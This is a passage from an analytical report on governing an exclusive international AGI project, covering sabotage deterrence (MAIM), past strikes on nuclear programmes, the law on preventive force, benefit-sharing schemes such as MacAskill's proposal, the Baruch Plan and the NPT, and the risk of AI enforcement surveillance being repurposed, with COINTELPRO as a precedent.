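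Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or was attacked, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection.

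MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware would have to reach chips in many places. Destroying 11 per cent of a project's chips would extend a 100-day training run to 112 days, and destroying half would extend it to 200. Better algorithms could also make up for lost hardware. At the standard estimate of algorithmic progress, a year of improvements would offset the loss of two-thirds of a project's chips.

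The threat also needs a red line that both sides can see. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems develop the next generation without people. MIRI objects that companies will approach this point gradually, and that the last stage might be too fast for a foreign government to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that stage to take months or years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. But a vague line is risky if governments can't see much of each other's work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly.

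In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The difference from nuclear deterrence appears in a simple model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that it disarms the enemy, D the damage if the enemy can retaliate, and I the cost of acting. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

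V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth about 12. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize must be worth 910. A rival's secure ability to retaliate therefore makes attack unattractive by lowering the chance of success. In the model's AGI race, D drops out of the formula, so even an enormous D gives a state no reason to hold back. The model assumes that waiting makes a state no safer, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe. That assumption seems too strong when only a few states can build AGI, since each one that stops removes some of the danger. The model still shows why fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race.

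### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. That would have been hard to do in secret, because the reactor was poorly suited to the purpose and French technicians and international inspectors would have been present.

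The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction before the raid. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and started a secret programme to enrich uranium. By one widely cited estimate, its staff grew from 400 to 7,000. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and later described publicly. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found and dismantled it.

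Defenders of the raid can say that it removed one route to a bomb and gained time. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But the raid also gave Iraq a stronger reason to want a bomb and led it to hide the work.

Israel's attack on Syria was more successful. On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it, partly because American intelligence agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until 2018, and its silence let President Assad avoid retaliating. Syria cleared the site and apparently never rebuilt the reactor. A single raid could do lasting damage because Syria had relied on North Korean help and had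 put most of its effort into one building.

Cyberattacks can avoid some of the dangers of bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, changed the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which MIRI puts at 11 per cent of those it could have affected. Obama administration officials reportedly believed the cyber campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Outside analysts were more sceptical, because Iran replaced the centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to Iran's nuclear programme.

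The strikes on Iran since June 2025 have been far larger. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, while the Pentagon later claimed one to two years. American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no sign in October that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

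So the attacks have probably delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they have also deprived inspectors of most of their knowledge of the programme. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the stock's fate has been uncertain ever since. The agency visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but could not enter any other site. It can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted the material, though Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is not evidence that Iran has done so.

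Libnanews also describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attack prevented the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026. Days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The 1998 bombing of Iraq also ended inspections there.

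In a 2010 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. In a 2011 study of the attacks' effects, they found that attacks could delay a programme, but only in limited circumstances. It's hard to tell how much the attacks changed the target governments' plans, because there are few cases and attackers tend to choose the programmes that worry them most, which those governments might have continued anyway.

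An AI programme would be easier to bomb than Iran's nuclear programme in one respect, because frontier data centres are so large and produce so much heat that they are hard to put underground, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. But the AI programme's operators could copy the model weights to another site before an attack, which Iran cannot do with uranium. The attacker would then have to find the copy and any cluster able to run it.

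### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet programme

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, and it knew that the Soviet Union wanted them too. General Groves argued in 1946 that a realistic America would destroy any atomic weapons programme outside its closest allies, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviets accept international control. The government never attacked the Soviet programme, and in the Baruch Plan it offered to place atomic energy under an international authority.

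One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. Its armed forces had shrunk from 12 million people to about 1.5 million, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent and would not by itself force a surrender.

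American intelligence was also poor. Officials did not know where all the important Soviet facilities were, and in July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. Even a successful attack would have ended the danger only if the United States had then occupied the country or bombed it repeatedly.

Many officials also thought an unprovoked attack was wrong. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he publicly advocated preventive war. NSC-68, a National Security Council paper from that spring, rejected the idea partly because Americans would find it repugnant.

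A state that led in AGI would have some of the same reasons for restraint. It would also have options that President Truman lacked, such as a cyberattack that delayed a rival without killing anyone. Because such an attack would seem to have less serious consequences, American restraint in the 1940s may be a poor guide to what an AGI project would do.

### Self-defence and preventive force

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

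Some lawyers take those words literally. Others accept force against an imminent attack, and usually cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that such an action could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Preventive force is aimed at a danger that may appear later. Most international lawyers consider it illegal without Security Council approval, and a UN panel took the same view in 2004.

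The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the Osirak raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The response to the Syrian raid was much quieter, but that did not make the raid legal.

Article XII claims that Article 51 and longstanding precedent support a right of self-defence that may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. That reading is much broader than most lawyers would accept. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the finished model could carry one out. Scher and colleagues could answer that a government would have no time to act once a superintelligence existed. That is a serious reason to change the law, but under Webster's test the attacker would still have to show that it could not wait.

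Members might be able to consent to Protective Actions in advance. The African Union's members gave it a right to intervene in their countries in cases such as genocide. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined, and obligations under the UN Charter override those in other treaties. Cyberattacks that caused physical damage would face the same problem. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force, although its experts disagreed over whether it was an armed attack.

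Trade restrictions are much easier to defend legally than sabotage or military force, because states are usually free to choose their trading partners unless they have promised otherwise. The legal risk and the risk of war therefore both increase when a state moves from trade restrictions to sabotage or force.

### Weak targets and nuclear-armed ones

None of the countries bombed in these cases had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and approached the Soviet Union about it. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. In 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might strike Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack them.

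Nuclear weapons do not make a country immune to attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed several Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. A limited attack on a data centre might also stay limited. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, whereas an American strike on a data centre in China would start a conflict between two nuclear powers, and each might think its survival was at stake.

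Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be willing to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible if enforcement means attacking a small state, but with a nuclear-armed rival they might reasonably decide that nuclear war was a greater danger than the AI project. The choice could become harder if AI projects were better protected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

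An enforcer would therefore probably use force against countries such as Iran but bargain with countries such as China. That would weaken the enforcer's normative legitimacy, since the danger from an AI system does not depend on whether its owner has nuclear weapons. It would also give unprotected states another reason to want them.

### How a monopoly could provoke an attack

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. That fear could lead a rival to attack first, even if the AI could not give the United States that power. A rival might also blame the government for what American companies do. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official national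 project would give them even more reason to do so.

A rival that expected an American monopoly could respond in several ways:

- **Race.** It could cut back on safety work and try to finish before the project did. Barnett warns that a war between the United States and China would increase the pressure to do this, while ending the diplomacy needed for joint limits.
- **Hide.** It could move its chips and researchers into secret sites, as Iraq did with its nuclear work after Osirak. The enforcer would then know less about the rival and might be more tempted to attack on weak evidence.
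- **Strike first.** It could sabotage or bomb the project while it still had the strength to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their best models.

Researchers disagree about how likely the last response is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his RAND colleagues at the low end. The danger would be greatest if the race coincided with another dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

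The project could try to reassure its rivals, which Patell and Guest think would be easier if the rivals were uncertain how much danger it posed. Suppose a Chinese official saw a 50 per cent chance that AI could give one state decisive power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use that power to threaten China's survival. The official would put the overall danger at 12.5 per cent. If American promises cut the last figure to 20 per cent, it would fall to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make war seem the worse risk.

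Such promises are hard to make believable. A government that broke its word would normally suffer in later dealings with other countries, but a government with overwhelming power might no longer care. Its leaders could also change, or want different things once they had the power. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival, but they regard the more effective versions as speculative.

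RAND researchers have proposed less aggressive alternatives to sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient so that an attacker would gain less from striking it. Resilience would protect an exclusive project from sabotage, but rivals would then have fewer ways to stop the project if they thought it was about to dominate them. Rivals would have less reason to feel threatened if they had some control over the project or a share of its output.

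## Winning consent with shared benefits

An enforcer would need less force if most governments preferred joining the project to building a rival. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares several international security agreements, notes that they often offer clear benefits to states that join or stay. How far benefits could replace coercion in an AGI monopoly depends on what each government thinks it would gain by refusing to join.

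### What membership has to be worth

Suppose a state would gain G from its own AGI project. The enforcer has a chance p of detecting the project, and the state loses L if that happens. The state complies if the value of membership, M, plus the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

M + pL ≥ G

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100, p is 0.5 and L is 60. The expected penalty is then 30, so M must be at least 70. If membership were worth nothing, L would have to be 200 to have the same effect, so the benefits replace 70% of the penalty.

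As AI becomes more valuable, G rises and the same offer stops working:

| Gain from a rival project (G) | Membership value needed if L stays at 60 | Penalty needed if M stays at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 200 | 170 | 260 |
| 400 | 370 | 660 |

A fixed payment would therefore soon be too small. A share of the project's profits might grow along with G, but that alone would not be quite enough. If G and M both doubled, to 200 and 140, and the penalty stayed the same, the state would be 30 short.

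The formula also assumes that a state with a rival project gets none of the benefits of membership. A state that joined and then cheated in secret would keep those benefits until someone caught it. The condition then becomes p(M + L) ≥ G, which raises the minimum M from 70 to 140, so generous benefits are a poor substitute for inspections.

G differs greatly between countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that signatories' incentives may depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of the next. A country with few chips would probably fail to build AGI anyway, so a modest offer might satisfy it, but China would want much more. Any government that thought AGI might kill everyone would also value its own project less.

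An enforcer can also encourage states to join by penalizing those that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify states' compliance with AI standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, other countries would have a strong reason to join, but many would do so to avoid the trade restrictions.

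### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher William MacAskill makes an unusually specific proposal in Forethought's January 2026 note on an international AGI project. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

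| Country's status | What it has to do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Invest, and ban frontier training outside the project | 52 per cent of the shares |
| The other eight founders | The same | 15 per cent of the shares between them |
| Later members, perhaps including China | Buy shares and follow the project's rules | Profits and votes in proportion to their shares, from a pool of 23 per cent that companies can also buy |
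| Non-members in good standing | Train nothing above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and attack no member | Part of a reserved 10 per cent of the shares, cheap access to some models, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty |
| Everyone else | Nothing | Exclusion from AI-related trade |

The United States would have enough votes to settle most questions alone, because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or judging whether a country is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would therefore need the support of both the United States and at least some other countries.

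Even that check might be weak. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority. It would still need the support of five other founders, but the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits that requirement.

To create the monopoly, a few democracies would form a coalition and then bargain with the United States. They could offer money, researchers and secure supplies of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Once the United States had agreed, the members would ban rival frontier training at home and might persuade chipmakers to sell their best products only to the members' joint AGI project. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise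 attempt. Other countries would get benefits for staying out of the race and lose AI-related trade if they entered it.

The limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's, so the enforcer would have far fewer people to police, at least until algorithmic progress forced it to lower the limit. Members could exceed the limit with the project's approval, if they accepted checks to confirm that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. Even though member governments had consented, they would still have to coerce any domestic developer that wanted to continue.

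The offer would probably appeal most to countries that have little chance of building AGI. The project would divide half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries in good standing and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent of the profits, and access to the models might be worth more to it than that. China would get about the same unless it bought more shares, which looks like a poor bargain for a country whose best models are only months behind the frontier.

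MacAskill concedes that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put some international limits on American control. This injustice weakens the project's normative legitimacy even if governments accept the project. He writes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that he has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development less dramatically than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

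MAGIC, the proposed single global laboratory, is more inclusive but vaguer. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that any country could join and that all signatories would share the benefits equitably. They expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Profits from automating work would come later, but they give no formula for dividing them. States that stayed out would face export controls even if they did not try to build AGI.

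MAGIC's benefits could also take years to arrive if the laboratory could not prove its models safe, even though signatories would stop frontier training at once.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States made a comparable offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous atomic activity, license and inspect the rest, do research, and promote peaceful uses. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

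Three disputes dominated the negotiations:

- **Punishment.** Baruch based his plan on an American report that had deliberately said nothing about punishing violators. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, its authors did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment.
- **The veto.** Baruch wanted to suspend the great powers' veto in the UN Security Council for atomic violations, because a state that seized an atomic plant might build a bomb within a year. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he said. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused any weakening of the veto.
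- **The order of disarmament.** Gromyko wanted a treaty that banned atomic bombs and required their destruction within three months, with inspections to follow. The United States wanted working controls first and would not say exactly when it would disarm. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

Both governments had reasonable fears about the order of disarmament. The United States relied on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet army. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified period. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin was close to having a bomb and did not want an agreement that might lock in the American advantage. In July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States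 tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, which is unlikely to have reassured him.

The dispute over the veto may have mattered less in practice. The experts who drafted the original American plan expected that a serious violation would probably lead to war, and a UN vote would not have made a war against a great power much easier. Wu suggests that the Americans missed a chance to compromise in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed letting the authority make some inspection decisions by majority vote.

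On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Talks continued without success until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls its failure "overdetermined", because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

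An AGI project would have more to offer than Baruch did, because AI is already a major industry, while in 1946 nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth economically. But AI's economic value also raises the gain from a rival project. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that more bombs add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a country has enough. A government might therefore not settle for second place.

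### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed an inequality that the Baruch Plan had promised to end. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it. All members, including the nuclear powers, also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

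About 190 states belong to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later left. All four built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. It is hard to say how much the promised benefits contributed, because Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American military protection, and many members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. Iraq remained a member, with the benefits that brought, throughout its secret nuclear weapons programme.

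Many NPT members without nuclear weapons complain that they have kept their promise while the nuclear powers have not. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the 1980s, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. In a 2017 vote, 122 states backed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Indian officials have called the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states "nuclear apartheid".

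India's case also shows that benefits can lose their effect. In 2008 the main nuclear exporting countries, at American urging, agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although India had tested bombs and remained outside the treaty. They had strategic and commercial reasons, but they gave India much of what other countries had received for giving up the bomb. An AGI project would face similar pressure to make exceptions for countries whose friendship or markets its members wanted.

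### Why a monopoly is harder to accept than a ban

Under a universal ban, each government gives up AGI in return for its rivals doing the same, whereas a monopoly lets the exempt party keep what the others surrender. The NPT shows that most states will tolerate an exemption, but the nuclear powers already had their weapons in 1968, and their exemption did not make them all-powerful. An exclusive AGI project might use its exemption to gain a much larger advantage.

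Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries. It would then be a world government in practice, and could decide for itself whether to share power. This is speculative, and progress might be slow enough for rivals to catch up. But a government asked to abandon its own project would have to consider this risk.

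Promised benefits are worth less to a government that doubts the project will keep its word. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which needed 70 from membership, thought the project had a 70 per cent chance of keeping its promises. The promised benefits would then have to be worth 100, as much as the rival project itself. Even that figure leaves out the harm an all-powerful project could do if it broke its promises.

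Compliance also weakens states by making their threat to withdraw less useful. A member of the NPT can leave on three months' notice, and an industrial country that left could probably still build a bomb within a few years. A country that had stayed out of AGI development for a decade might be unable to catch up, or the project might be able to stop it from trying. Under a ban on all AGI development, the threat to withdraw would remain more useful because nobody would have moved so far ahead.

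One advantage of a monopoly over a ban is that it could produce something to share. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft for a universal limit, offers only a good-faith effort to distribute the benefits of safe AI. A successful AGI project might have more to share, such as cures and enormous profits, but it would be harder to convince anyone that the sharing would continue.

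The project could partly overcome this by sharing benefits early, while other countries could still retaliate if it stopped. It could also give them some physical control. MacAskill proposes splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders and giving each founder's leaders a switch to disable the data centres. He admits that the United States might refuse the switches, and countries outside the founding group would not have one. Those countries would have to negotiate any protection before they gave up their own projects, because afterwards they would have much less to bargain with.

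## How surveillance built for AI could be turned to other uses

Even if every government joined an exclusive project willingly, the enforcer would have to watch for companies and small groups that broke the rules. It would keep registers of chips, records of what they compute and files on the people who know how to use them. A later government could turn much of this against people who have nothing to do with AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that some dangers could justify extreme surveillance anyway.

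### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

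The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which he describes by three features:

- **Weak policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Weak global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

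Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have confiscated such common materials or kept the method secret for long. Punishment would not have deterred people who were willing to die. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or over 8,000 people today. If each could destroy a city, police would have to watch everyone to catch nearly all of them before they acted.

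Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. If the software flags something suspicious, an official watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate the actual cost, but he thinks that at this price the system could pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

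Bostrom himself warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to force its views on everyone else. People who believed that the system recorded everything might also become more conventional and afraid to speak. He sees a further risk in a world government, because if it adopted a harmful ideology, no other country could show that a different system worked better.

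### What he recommends and what he only explores

The paper's policy summary states that a general ability to handle inventions that let individuals kill millions "would need" real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before anyone makes the invention. Some critics understandably read the paper as a call to build the panopticon, but it does not call for that.

That claim is conditional. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others could outweigh. He explicitly does not judge whether they do. The freedom tag is an illustration with a deliberately Orwellian name.

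His practical suggestions are much milder. He would begin with the fields where a black ball seems most likely. For biotechnology, he proposes tracking key equipment, checking customers, vetting laboratory staff and improving whistleblower systems. The plans for AI enforcement include close equivalents of all four.

His argument for watching individuals fits AI less well. He mentions the race to build superintelligence as a case where competition tempts a few powerful actors to take risks. For such problems he looks to global governance, and he thinks stronger domestic surveillance might worsen conflict between states. His case for watching everyone would apply to AI only if small groups could train or run a catastrophically dangerous model on ordinary equipment. He also limits his argument to acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. Most people would oppose destroying a city, but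 it is far from clear that they would oppose training a model in competition with a government project.

Supporters of a monopoly can cite one passage from Bostrom. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He presents this as a consequence of the argument and does not recommend it.

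### How a change of command could repurpose the system

Because a surveillance system takes years to build, Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". The cameras, databases and trained staff would already exist, so a new ruler would only have to change who may search the data and what they search for. The public would also be less likely to stop this, because opposition is most likely to succeed earlier, while a government is still asking for money and new laws.

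How close an AI enforcement system would come to this depends on what a new ruler would have to add.

| Part of the system | What a new ruler could do with it unchanged | What it would not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Find and seize the computing power of critics or business rivals | Any knowledge of what people say |
| Workload logs | Learn what companies are developing, and read users' data if the logs contain it | Users' data, if the logs hold only power use and code fingerprints |
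| Traffic analysis by internet providers | See who communicates with whom, including journalists' sources | The content of encrypted messages |
| Files on researchers | Blacklist, blackmail or arrest them | Information about most other people |
| Remote licences for chips | Switch off the AI services an opponent relies on | Control over ordinary computers |

The traffic records and the files on researchers would be the easiest to misuse, because they already describe people and their contacts. Other parts would be of little use to a secret police force. A power sensor in a data centre can't identify a dissident, and a device that samples the data passing between two AI chips doesn't show whom a journalist called. How easily workload logs could be misused would depend on whether they were designed to store what users typed.

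Governments used to need many people to read the information they collected. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time employees for 16 million citizens. AI can now do much of the reading. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen civil liberties groups warned Congress that AI tools make it cheaper than ever to compile and analyse Americans' data. An exclusive project would make this problem worse, since the government enforcing the monopoly might also own the world's most capable AI.

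### Data centres and home computers

Most of the few hundred large data centres belong to companies, which can hire lawyers and usually know that inspectors are there. Monitoring home computers would intrude on people's private lives and produce far more false alarms. At a daily rate of one false alarm per million machines or sites, 1,000 data centres would produce roughly one every three years, while a billion home computers would produce 1,000 a day.

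A ruler who took over a register of data centres could not use it to watch people at home without putting new software or hardware on their machines. So a system limited to data centres is not turnkey totalitarianism in the full sense. But it could grow into something closer if the amount of computing power considered safe kept falling or a dangerous model leaked, and each extension to smaller machines would seem a small step from the last.

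Monitoring a small number of sites could also expose a large number of people. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants that run in a few hundred data centres. If inspectors searched conversations there for forbidden research, they would have access to much of what the public asks, writes and worries about.

### COINTELPRO

Democracies have built surveillance powers for one purpose and used them for another. The FBI began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. It later extended the methods to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations and the student left. Agents used information from informants and files to get people fired, break up marriages and turn groups against one another. A Senate committee led by Frank Church reported in 1976 that FBI headquarters had approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions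 and held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files.

The FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King shows how monitoring approved for one purpose could be turned to another. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on King's telephones because officials suspected that one of his advisers was a communist. The FBI then bugged King's hotel rooms and collected material about his private life. In 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he took as an attempt to make him kill himself.

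COINTELPRO came to light through a burglary and a lawsuit rather than official oversight. In March 1971 burglars stole more than 1,000 documents from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended the programme within two months. One stolen paper contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and a television reporter, Carl Stern, successfully sued the government for documents that explained it.

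In the reforms that followed, the attorney general issued guidelines in 1976 that restricted domestic security investigations, and Congress set up permanent intelligence committees. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required the government to get a court order before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a later attorney general loosened the FBI's guidelines.

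### The telephone-records programme

Those attacks also led the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006 the secret court that FISA had created approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant, because it could not know in advance which ones it would need.

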